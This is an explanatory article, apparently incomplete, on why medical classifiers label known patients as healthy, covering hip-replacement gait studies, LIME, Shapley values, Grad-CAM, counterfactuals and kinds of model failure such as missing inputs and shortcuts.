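# Explaining individual misclassified patients in medical classifiers: model failure, patient status or outlier

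## How a patient comes to be classified as healthy

A medical classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to a class, such as "patient" or "healthy", based on measurements like a blood panel, an X-ray image or a recording of someone walking. Its developers train it on cases whose class they already know and test it on others. Almost every such model misclassifies some test cases, and classifying a known patient as healthy is an error with clear clinical importance.

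A local explanation describes why the model gave its output for one case, usually through an attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution. An attribution may show that a patient's knee movement pushed the model towards "healthy", but it does not show whether the model failed, the patient's knee really does move like a healthy one, or the recording was so unusual that the model had little basis for its prediction. The difference matters because a failing model needs repair, a recovered patient may only need an updated record, and an unusual case needs somebody to look at it.

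### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most classifiers compute a score, which measures how strongly the measurements point to one class, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as "patient". A man with a score of 0.48 and a woman with a score of 0.03 are then both classified as healthy. The distance between score and threshold, called the margin, is a simple measure of confidence. It is 0.02 for him and 0.47 for her. If the developers lowered the threshold to 0.45, the man would be classified as a patient even though neither his health nor his score had changed, and so would every healthy person who scored between 0.45 and 0.5.

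The gait studies discussed below rely mainly on support vector machines, which draw a boundary through the space of measurements to separate the two groups. A case's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far from it. Stetter, van Drongelen and Stein (2025), who studied people with hip osteoarthritis before and after joint replacement, used that distance directly as a measure of how good a person's gait is.

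To judge a prediction, one needs something to compare it with. This is the reference label, the class recorded for the case. Comparing the two gives four possible outcomes:

| | Label: patient | Label: healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prediction: patient** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Prediction: healthy** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which prediction and label agree, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of labelled patients that the classifier identifies as patients. Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of labelled healthy cases that it identifies as healthy. Teufl, Taetz and colleagues (2019) calculated all three in *Towards an Inertial Sensor-Based Wearable Feedback System* for a classifier of 1,856 gait cycles, 1,402 from healthy people and 454 from hip patients. A model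 that classified every cycle as healthy would have an accuracy of 75.5% and a sensitivity of zero, so accuracy can be fairly high even when a classifier misses every patient.

A case is misclassified when its prediction and its label disagree, whichever of the two is right. In a study of hip replacement, the label "patient" means that the person has had a hip replaced. That is seldom in doubt, but the label may no longer describe how the person walks. When Stetter and colleagues applied their classifiers to patients 7 to 25 months after surgery, between 27.8% and 51.8% of them, depending on the subgroup, were still classified as pathological. The rest, roughly half to nearly three quarters, were classified as healthy. These are false negatives by the table above, but Stetter and colleagues interpret the shift as an improvement in gait, which is surely the better description of many of them.

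### The hip-replacement gait study

*Interpretability of Input Representations for Gait Classification* (Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues, 2020), a small German study, contains a clear example of the problem. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the walk of 20 patients, about two weeks after a total hip replacement, from that of 27 healthy people. Each person walked for six minutes wearing seven inertial sensors on the lower body, which recorded acceleration and rotation. From these signals the researchers reconstructed the angles of both hips, knees and ankles and the motion of the pelvis, all in three planes.

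The researchers then cut each recording into gait cycles, each running from one contact of a foot with the ground to the next contact of the same foot. They discarded cycles whose duration was more than two standard deviations from that person's average and stretched or compressed the rest to 100 time steps. They kept twenty cycles per person, 940 in all.

The question of the study was how the form of the input affects accuracy and interpretability, so the same cycles went into the classifiers in three forms:

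- whole waveforms, meaning all 21 movement curves laid end to end (2,100 values per cycle);
- 74 simple statistics of the kind clinicians already use, such as the maximum, minimum and range of each angle and the difference between the operated and the other side;
- 8,349 features that a program called tsfresh generated automatically, many of them hard to translate back into movement. One typical feature records, as a yes or no, whether the standard deviation of a knee curve exceeds a set fraction of its range.

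The researchers tested the classifiers in five rounds. In each round they held back all the cycles of four patients and four healthy subjects, trained on everyone else's cycles, and classified the 160 they had held back. Each patient was tested in exactly one round. The best mean accuracy was 95.88% with waveforms, 97.38% with simple statistics and 100% with the automatic features, which means about 33, 21 and 0 errors in 800 test cycles. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of twelve combinations of algorithm and data scaling, and the researchers chose the best using the same test results that they report.

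Dindorf and colleagues examined individual predictions with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. They show its output for three cycles. Two of them, one from a patient and one from a healthy subject, were classified correctly, and few segments of their curves supported the wrong class. The third came from a patient, but the waveform classifier labelled it healthy. Most of the segments with the largest effect on this prediction supported "healthy", including parts of the ankle rotation and knee flexion curves, and in those segments the patient's movement resembled that of the healthy subjects. The classifier that used simple statistics made the same error.

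Dindorf and colleagues offer two explanations. The patient may have shown "fewer pathologic gait patterns" than the other patients, in which case the classifier could be useful as an objective indicator of progress in rehabilitation. Alternatively, the gait cycle may have been an outlier that the model could not handle. They do not choose between the two, but conclude that automatic systems depend on experts in such cases because the right decision takes knowledge and experience that the systems lack.

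### What the misclassified cycle can support

The example is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the classifier mislabeled a single gait cycle, about one second of walking, while a physician makes decisions about a person. The patient contributed twenty cycles. If the other nineteen were classified as pathological, a majority vote would have classified the patient correctly, and the odd cycle might reflect only one good step. If most of the twenty were classified as healthy, the suggestion that this patient walks better than the others becomes much more interesting. The total of thirty-three misclassified cycles doesn't show which is the case, because the errors could be spread across the whole sample or come mostly from two people. Dindorf and colleagues mention averaging each person's cycles as an alternative that removes variation between steps.

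Errors in this kind of data can be concentrated in one person. In *Feature extraction and gait classification in hip replacement patients*, Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell which hip had been operated on, using data from 22 patients at a single clinic, 14 to 21 days after surgery. Its overall accuracy was 91.09%, with 98 errors in 1,100 gait cycles. About half of these errors came from one patient, P4, for whom the classifier gave the wrong side in all 50 cycles. On several of the important measurements, P4's asymmetry ran in the opposite direction to the other patients'. An error repeated across all of a patient's cycles reflects a consistent mismatch between that patient and the model, which a clinician can investigate much more easily than an isolated error in one cycle.

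Two weeks is also early for a recovered gait, which counts against the more hopeful reading. Teitz, Granot-Hershkovitz and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Functional Gait Recovery Trajectories After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty*, followed 350 hip patients with smartphone sensors and found that the average patient took about four weeks just to return to the level of the last days before surgery, when the hip was already bad enough to replace. Giannatos, Siozos and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo biomechanics after total hip arthroplasty*, reviewed 50 studies and found that walking speed and stride length stay below those of control groups even a year after the operation, although some patients reach joint movement like that of controls.

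All this makes it unlikely that the patient in the 2020 study had fully recovered, but this person could still have been only mildly impaired. The patient recordings came from the 2019 study by Teufl and colleagues, who recruited only people who could walk steadily for at least four minutes without support and were cleared to put their full weight on the leg. The sample therefore leans towards fitter patients at two weeks, and it would not be surprising if a few of them had a nearly normal stride.

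A more serious difficulty is that the healthy subjects differed from the patients in age and weight as well as health. Their mean age was 24.6 years and their mean weight 70.4 kg, compared with 57.8 years and 83.9 kg for the patients. Dindorf and colleagues say that they cannot rule out an effect of these differences on the classification, and that the study needs repeating with a matched group. Footwear and floor probably differed too. In the 2019 study, the patients wore shoes for hygiene and walked on a slightly inclined walkway, while the healthy group walked barefoot on a normal floor. The 2020 study may well have inherited that difference along with the data. A classifier trained on such groups can reach a high accuracy partly by separating young from middle-aged walkers, or bare feet from shoes. If it classifies a patient as healthy, this may mean that the patient walks like a light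 25-year-old, which is related to having a well-functioning hip but is not the same thing.

It is debatable how much this matters. Teufl and colleagues, whose groups had the same weakness, point to earlier research in which age changed hip movement only slightly. Older people had, if anything, a slightly larger range of hip motion, so an older control group might have differed from the patients even more. Teufl and colleagues also know of no evidence that the two legs become less alike with age. These arguments are reasonable for the hip but weaker for the ankle, and ankle rotation was among the movements that pushed the misclassified cycle towards "healthy". Footwear could also plausibly alter ankle rotation, and Dindorf and colleagues note that inertial sensors measure least accurately in the plane where it occurs.

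Stetter and colleagues made a closer comparison, with patients and controls whose mean ages were 61.3 and 63.5 years and who all walked barefoot. Before surgery, when every patient had a hip due for replacement, their classifiers assigned only 51.4% to 85.2% of patients, depending on the subgroup, to the pathological class. The design differs from the 2020 study in too many ways (timing, equipment, force measurements, one averaged waveform per person) for the gap between the results to measure the effect of age. But it suggests that near-perfect separation of hip patients from healthy people is unlikely once the groups are alike in other respects, and that patients on the healthy side of the boundary will then be common.

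The third form of input, the automatic features, gave an accuracy of 100%, which implies that the cycle in question was classified correctly. Something in the recording therefore distinguished it from the healthy cycles, and the other two classifiers missed it. This is some evidence that those two models failed. The evidence would be stronger if the distinguishing feature were known to relate to the hip and not to age or shoes, but the automatic features are the hardest to interpret. The agreement between the waveform and simple-statistics classifiers is not independent evidence either, since the simple statistics are maxima, minima and ranges of the same waveforms.

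The field has grown since 2020 but made little progress on this point. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) searched four databases up to October 2024 and included 31 studies, among them the hip study. Sixteen used explanation methods that work with any type of model, and fourteen of these explained individual predictions. Only one reported fidelity, meaning how accurately the explanation represented the model's decision logic. Most of the 31 named their method but gave no quantitative measure of its fidelity, consistency or stability. Xiang and colleagues also excluded 32 studies because their models performed poorly, reasoning that explanations of a weak model teach little about gait. This is sensible for their purpose, but it selects for papers with few misclassified cases. In *Clinical Translation of Artificial Intelligence-Driven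 Gait Analysis*, a scoping review of foot-pressure and ground-force data up to May 2026, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found 15 eligible clinical studies and consider the step into clinical use still uncertain.

### Three candidate causes

Dindorf and colleagues name two possibilities, and their own remarks about age and weight point to another. Put generally, a known patient can come out as healthy for any of these reasons:

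- **Model failure.** The prediction is wrong about the patient's actual condition, and the reason lies in the model, its inputs or its threshold. In the hip study this would mean that the patient's walk was clearly impaired during that cycle and the classifier weighed the wrong movements, perhaps because it had learned to recognise age.
- **Patient status.** The patient's actual condition at the time of measurement differs from what the reference label suggests. The person walks nearly normally, or the label is out of date, or someone entered it wrongly in the first place.
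- **Outlier.** The measurements lie far from the data on which the model was trained, or are very rare in them, so that the model's output has little experience behind it. Whether this is a cause of model failure or a category of its own is partly a matter of definition.

The three explanations do not exclude one another, and P4, from the 2021 study, fits all of them to some degree. The classifier was wrong about a documented fact, the side of the operation. The patient's condition also differed from what the label suggests, because on several measurements the operated side moved like the other patients' healthy side. No one else among the 22 people showed that pattern, so the classifier had no comparable case to learn from.

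## What a local explanation says about one prediction

Dindorf and colleagues used LIME to find out why their classifier mistook a hip patient's gait cycle for a healthy one. LIME is one of three attribution methods that recur throughout the medical literature. The other two are Shapley values, which researchers use mostly on tables of measurements, and Grad-CAM, which works on images. The three methods compute different things, even though their numbers seem comparable, and the differences matter when drawing a conclusion about one patient.

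### LIME

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it on the reasoning that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the classifier's outputs and no access to its inner workings. It has four steps:

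1. Perturb the case, making many altered copies of it. For an image, this means greying out random patches; for a blood panel, drawing new values for some of the measurements.
2. Query the classifier, running it on every copy and recording the score.
3. Weight the copies by proximity, so that those most like the original count most.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted copies. Its coefficients are the explanation.

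In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, πₓ holds the proximity weights, L measures how badly g reproduces the scores of f near x, and Ω penalises complicated candidates. In the standard version, L is a weighted sum of squared errors, Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z is an altered copy and z′ is its simplified description (which patches are present, for example). The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance. The width σ sets how far a patient's neighbourhood extends, and the user or the software has to choose it.

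Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model has classified as having flu. In the explanation, sneezing and headache support the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. The main weakness they identify is that no linear model will fit the classifier's score well if it curves sharply even close to the case, so they suggest reporting how well the simple model fits the altered copies.

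A local explanation also depends on less obvious choices, such as the software's default settings. Patel (2026) compares LIME and Shapley-based explanations on census income data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, and points out that the LIME library by default sorts every continuous measurement into quarters of its distribution. If hip range is normally distributed, values 0.8 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean both fall in the top quarter, so LIME describes them identically.

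### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among the players who earned it together. In a classifier, the players are the input features and the payout is the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

The calculation starts from a score with no information about the patient, reveals the features one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the score. Because the change can depend on what is already on the table, the method averages over every possible order. With M features, F the full set and v(S) the expected score given only the features in S, the contribution of feature i is

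φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The starting score v(∅) is the baseline. It's normally the model's average output over a set of reference cases called the background. The contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and this baseline:

f(x) = v(∅) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two others: a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to have these properties. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, notes that they do not sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so one cannot check whether the explanation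 leaves anything out.

Exact Shapley values are often impractical to compute because the formula runs over all subsets of features, and the 74 simple statistics of the hip study have about 1.9 × 10²² subsets. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the solution gives Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, a faster method computes the values exactly. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) explained 50 cases from tree models in under 0.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 102 seconds for the same cases on a support vector machine, the type of model that most of the gait studies use.

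### A worked gait example

Suppose a small classifier, invented here but modelled loosely on the hip study, uses four measurements: hip range (H), knee range (K), ankle rotation (A) and step width (W), each in standard deviations from the mean. Its score is the log-odds of "patient":

log-odds = −1.5H − 1.0K + 0.8A + 0·W

Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5, which is the threshold. More movement at the hip and knee lowers the score, more ankle rotation raises it, and step width has no effect. A known patient has H = 0.8, K = 0.5, A = 0.5 and W = 0.

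| Measurement | Value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip range | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Knee range | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Ankle rotation | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Step width | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.3 |

The probability of "patient" is 1 / (1 + e^1.3), or about 0.21, so the classifier calls this person healthy.

Multiplying value by weight gives the Shapley values only under certain assumptions. The model has to be linear in the quantity under explanation, which is the log-odds here. The baseline has to be a background whose means are all zero. And the measurements have to be independent of each other, or the method has to fill in absent measurements without regard to the ones already revealed. Lundberg and Lee show that each contribution is then the weight times the distance from the mean, w(x − E[x]). (They give the model's constant term as the baseline, which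 is correct only when the means are zero, as in this example.)

If we explain the probability instead of the log-odds, each measurement's contribution depends on the order in which the measurements are revealed. If we start from a person with every measurement at the mean, revealing hip range lowers the probability by 0.22 when it comes directly after knee range and by 0.29 when it comes directly after ankle rotation. Averaged over all orders, the contributions are about −0.26 for the hip, −0.11 for the knee and +0.08 for the ankle, which takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.21. In this case the ranking is the same as in the table but the numbers differ, so a published attribution is hard to interpret unless the paper states which scale it uses.

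The table shows what moved the model's prediction. A hip range well above average contributed most of the push towards "healthy", the knee contributed some, and the ankle pushed weakly the other way.

We can't tell from the contributions whether the patient is well. A large hip range may come from a hip that moves freely, a sensor that slipped on the thigh, or a compensating swing of the pelvis that the software counted as hip movement, and the contribution is −1.2 in each case. The zero for step width is also easy to misread. The model gives that measurement no weight, so the contributions and the prediction would be exactly the same if this patient's step width were three standard deviations above the mean, as it sometimes is in people with poor balance.

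### The choice of baseline

The example used the average of everyone as its baseline, but the average healthy person or the average patient could serve instead. Suppose half the people in the data are patients, the average healthy person has H = 0.6, K = 0.4 and A = −0.3, and the average patient has H = −0.6, K = −0.4 and A = 0.3.

| Baseline | Its log-odds (probability) | Hip | Knee | Ankle | Total |
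| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0 (0.50) | −1.20 | −0.50 | +0.40 | −1.30 |
| Healthy people | −1.54 (0.18) | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.64 | +0.24 |
| Patients | +1.54 (0.82) | −2.10 | −0.90 | +0.16 | −2.84 |

Every row explains the same error and ends at the same log-odds of −1.3. When this person is compared with everyone, the hip is the main reason for the prediction. When the comparison is with healthy people, the ankle matters most and the total is slightly positive, which means this person looks a little more like a patient than the average healthy person does. When the comparison is with other patients, the hip contributes most and the knee adds a good deal, because both move much better than those patients' hips and knees.

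All the rows are correct, but the third is the one to use for explaining why the model did not group this person with the other patients, and the second for finding remaining impairment. The second row is useful only if the healthy group is a suitable comparison. In the hip study, a healthy baseline would have compared middle-aged patients with people about a generation younger.

In practice, the baseline is often a technical default. Patel used 40 rows from the training data and avoided the common shortcut of averaging rows into clusters, because the average of two occupation codes can be a code that matches no occupation. Alalawi used 30 cluster averages for two of his five models. His reference data for LIME included artificial patients, added to make all four classes the same size, although 88% of the real records came from blood donors without liver disease. A "typical" case in that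 reference data is therefore much sicker than a typical case in the original records.

### Grad-CAM and counterfactual explanations

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, the usual type of model for X-rays and scans. Such a network turns an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last set of these maps. The user picks a class c with score y. For each map Aᵏ, the method computes how much y would change with a small change at each position (i, j) and averages over the map's Z positions:

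αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets everything negative to zero:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image. The whole procedure takes little more computation than one pass through the network, but the map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, which can be larger than a small lesion.

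Because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, a heatmap for "healthy" leaves out any region that counted against that label. When a sick patient is classified as healthy, seeing whether the network responded to the lesion therefore requires a second map for the disease class. The evidence that an X-ray is normal is largely the absence of abnormal findings, which has no obvious location to highlight. Grad-CAM's values also don't have to add up to the score, so nobody can check that the bright regions account for it.

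A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The gait patient's prediction is 1.3 log-odds below the threshold. A hip range 0.87 standard deviations lower would be enough to reach it, as would a knee range 1.3 lower or an ankle rotation 1.63 higher. The method needs no baseline, but there are always several such changes, and the choice among them is somewhat arbitrary.

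Alalawi's hepatitis study shows how arbitrary counterfactuals can be. It used DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals at once, to find changes that would move a patient from "cirrhosis" to "blood donor". Two of the four counterfactuals changed only the liver enzyme ALT, cholesterol, creatinine or total protein. The third mainly lowered the enzyme AST, and the fourth mainly lowered another enzyme, GGT. A separate run for the same patient raised albumin by 2.5 standard deviations and bilirubin by 2.2. High bilirubin usually indicates liver trouble, so that counterfactual describes a quirk of the model's boundary and would make a strange treatment goal.

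In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) prefer abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If all four gait measurements stay within two standard deviations of the mean, hip and knee range together guarantee "healthy" for this patient, because even the most extreme ankle rotation would leave the log-odds at −0.1. Unlike explanations from LIME or KernelSHAP, an abductive explanation is exact, but it too describes only the model.

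### Repeated runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so running it twice on the same patient and model can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in the method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, still lists stability among LIME's main problems, along with fidelity (whether the simple model matches the classifier) and locality (whether the explanation is specific to the case).

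The obvious precaution is to repeat the run. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each patient it explained. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, measures agreement between runs by the average rank correlation between all pairs, where 1 means that every run puts the regions in the same order. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a different measure and finds that a modest number of runs is usually enough to estimate it. On its diabetes data, SHAP gave practically the same attributions every time.

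Patel made the most careful recent comparison. He trained one model, froze it, and used both methods to explain its predictions for the same 120 people, running KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times with different random seeds. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. The size of this difference may not carry over to a hospital, because the data were about income, not illness, and the two methods had unequal computing budgets. LIME was also less consistent in the other evidence.

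Patel's more useful idea is a noise floor, the amount by which an attribution moves when only the seed changes. He replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, in six different ways, and checked whether the attribution for age moved by more than this floor. KernelSHAP's attribution did so in all six cases, and LIME's, on its original scale, in only two. LIME may have registered fewer changes because it is noisier, so this result doesn't show that it is more robust. KernelSHAP's movement is not simply an error either, because the model did receive a different age. Still, between 45% and 94% of people had a markedly different SHAP attribution while their predicted class stayed the same. The three most important features almost never changed, so rankings seem safer to interpret than exact amounts.

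The same test would be easy to apply to a misclassified patient. If ankle rotation contributes +0.4 in one run and −0.1 in the next, we can't conclude whether it raised or lowered the model's output. Many researchers fix the random seed, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would give a different answer.

The problem may be worse for rare diseases. Rai and colleagues (2025), whose work Alalawi reviews, tested both methods on British lung-cancer records and found that they became less consistent as the classes became more unequal in size. Most screening data have very unequal classes.

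### Correlated features and impossible patients

Repeating the run does not remove the distortion caused by correlated measurements, because it is the same every time. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, warn that SHAP may give a low score to a feature strongly linked to the disease if a correlated feature already carries the same information. A LIME coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the rest stay constant, which they consider unrealistic when features tend to change together, as cholesterol and body mass index do.

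In the gait example, suppose step width has a correlation of 0.8 with hip range, and the patient's step width is 1.0 instead of 0. If the method fills in absent measurements without regard to the others, hip range still gets −1.2 and step width still gets zero. If the method uses the correlation, a step width of 1.0 implies an expected hip range of 0.8, which is exactly the patient's value. Whichever of the two comes first in the order then gets the whole −1.2, so on average each gets −0.6, even though the model doesn't use step width at all.

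Patel, borrowing a phrase from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, describes this choice as being "true to the model or true to the data". A developer looking for a fault in the classifier would want the first version, in which an unused measurement gets zero. A clinician who wants to know which measurements are associated with a healthy-looking result may find the second more useful.

A method that ignores the correlations also has to run the classifier on people who could not exist. *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* (Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr, 2019) describes one patient with a resting blood pressure of 80 over 60 and another with 150 over 94. KernelSHAP combines values from the patient whose prediction is being explained with values from background patients, so it could easily combine these two into a person with 80 over 94. Nobody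 has such a blood pressure, because the first number is by definition the higher one. The model will still score this person, and the score goes into the attribution. Gait curves have the same problem, since replacing one segment of a knee curve can leave a jump that no knee could make.

This can do severe damage, depending on how the model behaves where it had no training data, which accuracy figures don't measure. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues in which a deliberately biased model behaved well on impossible inputs, so both LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for it. A medical classifier is unlikely to be designed to do this, but nothing in its training prevents it from behaving oddly on such inputs.

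### Disagreement between methods

On medical data, the agreement between LIME and SHAP ranges from good to hardly better than chance. In Alalawi's study of 615 liver patients and blood donors, the two methods' lists of the five most important features shared between one and four entries. The average was 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. Two random lists of five from the twelve features would share 2.1 on average, so the agreement for logistic regression was only slightly better than chance. This is odd, because logistic regression is the simplest of the five models and leaves both methods the least to approximate. A likely reason is that Alalawi compared SHAP rankings over many patients and all classes with LIME explanations of single representative patients. He himself calls the comparison a heuristic.

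*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the methods on the same abstracts of medical papers, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items on either list. SHAP and LIME averaged 0.31, or just under five shared words between two lists of ten, and no other pair of methods agreed more. Explanations were more stable when the model was more confident. If this pattern also holds for patients, explanations will be least dependable for cases near the threshold, where many misclassified patients lie.

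Earlier image studies found much the same. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, by Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, compared LIME, SHAP and a related method called RISE on 56 mammograms. Any two methods shared 20 to 30% of their most important pixels, and all three shared under 10%. Two radiologists scored the explanations of ten images and gave none full marks. *SHAMSUL*, by Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023), compared four methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored highest for matching radiologists' outlines, but LIME's maps looked the most medically meaningful. Both comparisons with radiologists test whether a map resembles expert opinion, and a map can fail that test because the model itself relied on the wrong part of the image.

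Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correct. For the four-feature gait model, LIME with continuous measurements would return roughly the model's weights, −1.5, −1.0, +0.8 and 0, for every patient, because it estimates how steeply the score changes with each feature. Shapley values also depend on how far the patient is from the baseline. For a patient with a hip range of 0.1 and a knee range of 1.5, LIME would rank the hip first, while Shapley values would rank the knee first, with contributions of −1.5 for the knee and −0.15 for the hip. A clinician who saw only the two rankings would wrongly think that one of the methods had failed.

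Other disagreements may arise only because the signs in the two explanations refer to different classes. Elshawi and colleagues explained the same hypertension predictions with LIME and Shapley values. For a 67-year-old whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk, age and poor exercise capacity raised the risk according to LIME but lowered it according to the Shapley values. A correctly classified patient in the same study gives reason to doubt the Shapley signs. The model gave this patient a 98% probability of high risk, yet all five features in the Shapley plot lowered that probability. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. If that average was 50% or less, the contributions must total at least +0.48, and the eight features outside the plot would have had to outweigh the five inside it by that much. It seems more likely that the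 plot refers to the opposite class. LIME has no sum rule that would allow a comparable check.

Changing the model can alter an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three networks for lung-cancer images gave almost identical predictions, with correlations of about 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Some of that gap may come from LIME's randomness, since even two runs on one network would not match perfectly. Salih and colleagues explained one person's predicted heart-attack status under four models of similar accuracy. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two of them and against it in the other two. For the misclassified hip patient, the role of ankle rotation and knee flexion is therefore specific to one waveform classifier. Another classifier, trained on the same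 cycles and just as accurate, could have made the same error because of different movements.

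## Model failure

A model failure is a prediction that is wrong about the patient's actual condition because of the model, its inputs or its threshold. If a hip patient limps and the classifier classifies her as healthy, that is a model failure, and the fix depends on which of these caused it. If she walks normally, the same prediction is not a model failure, even though the study counts it as an error.

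One way to separate the kinds of failure is to ask what change would have corrected the error. The change has to improve classification across all patients, because moving the threshold far enough will correct any single error.

| Kind | Change that would correct it |
| --- | --- |
| Missing input | Add a measurement that the model never received |
| Underweighted evidence | Give more weight to a measurement that the model already has |
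| Shortcut | Stop the model relying on a feature that tracks the label in training but not the disease |
| Misplaced threshold | Move the threshold and leave the scores alone |
| Overlap between classes | None, as long as the measurements stay the same |

### Missing inputs

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes work with a New York hospital that wanted to predict early which emergency patients its doctors would admit. The first classifier used only the medications each patient had received. One of the drugs behind many of its errors was diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast medium that patients receive before a scan. Doctors admitted 31 of the 103 patients whose prediction depended on this drug. They presumably based their decisions on the scan results, but the classifier's data showed only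 that a scan was planned.

An attribution for one of these patients lists a contribution for the contrast medium but none for the scan result, which was never an input. Nothing in the list indicates that an item is missing, so only someone who knows why doctors order contrast medium would notice the omission.

Images have the same limit. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sharpens very fast PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The software makes lesions easier to see but cannot restore information that the scanner didn't capture, so small lesions with little tracer remain hard to see.

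### Underweighted evidence and the cardiac-arrest patient

Sometimes a model gives too little weight to warning signs in the data. *Characterising risk of in-hospital mortality following cardiac arrest using machine learning* (Nanayakkara, Fogarty and colleagues, 2018) may contain an example. The study used records of 39,566 intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand, 45.5% of whom died in hospital. Its best models reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 and 0.81 for two established severity scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

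The researchers applied LIME to a patient who died despite a predicted survival probability of 78%. Intact neurological status and the absence of chronic lung disease and liver failure favoured survival. A creatinine level above 171 μmol/l (a sign of failing kidneys), fast breathing and an age of 82 counted against it. The median peak creatinine was 101 μmol/l among survivors and 146 μmol/l among those who died, so this patient's kidney function was poor even compared with that of other patients who died.

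The explanation suggests that the model used both kidney function and the patient's age and counted them in the right direction, which makes some cruder faults unlikely. But it does not show whether the model underweighted them, because it contains no standard for how much they should have counted. It also gives creatinine only as "above 171", so values of 172 and 600 would look the same.

If a survival probability of 78% is accurate, about 22 of every 100 such patients die, and this patient may have been one of them. To show underweighting, the researchers would have to collect patients over 80 with high creatinine and similar predictions, and count the deaths. If 40 out of 100 had died, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the model would need to give more weight to something these patients share.

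Missing inputs are a serious alternative explanation. The registry had no data from before the patient reached hospital, such as whether anyone saw the collapse or attempted resuscitation, and none on treatments or end-of-life wishes. If this patient died after a decision to stop treatment, the LIME chart would look the same. Nanayakkara and colleagues also filled gaps in the records with the average for the patient's age group. LIME treats these values like measured ones, so a chart can show a blood result lowering a patient's predicted risk even though the value was never measured.

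### Shortcuts and the chest drain

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives examples of shortcuts, including pen marks beside skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19. The best-documented shortcut is probably the chest drain. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is clearly visible on an X-ray, and it is usually there because someone has already diagnosed the pneumothorax.

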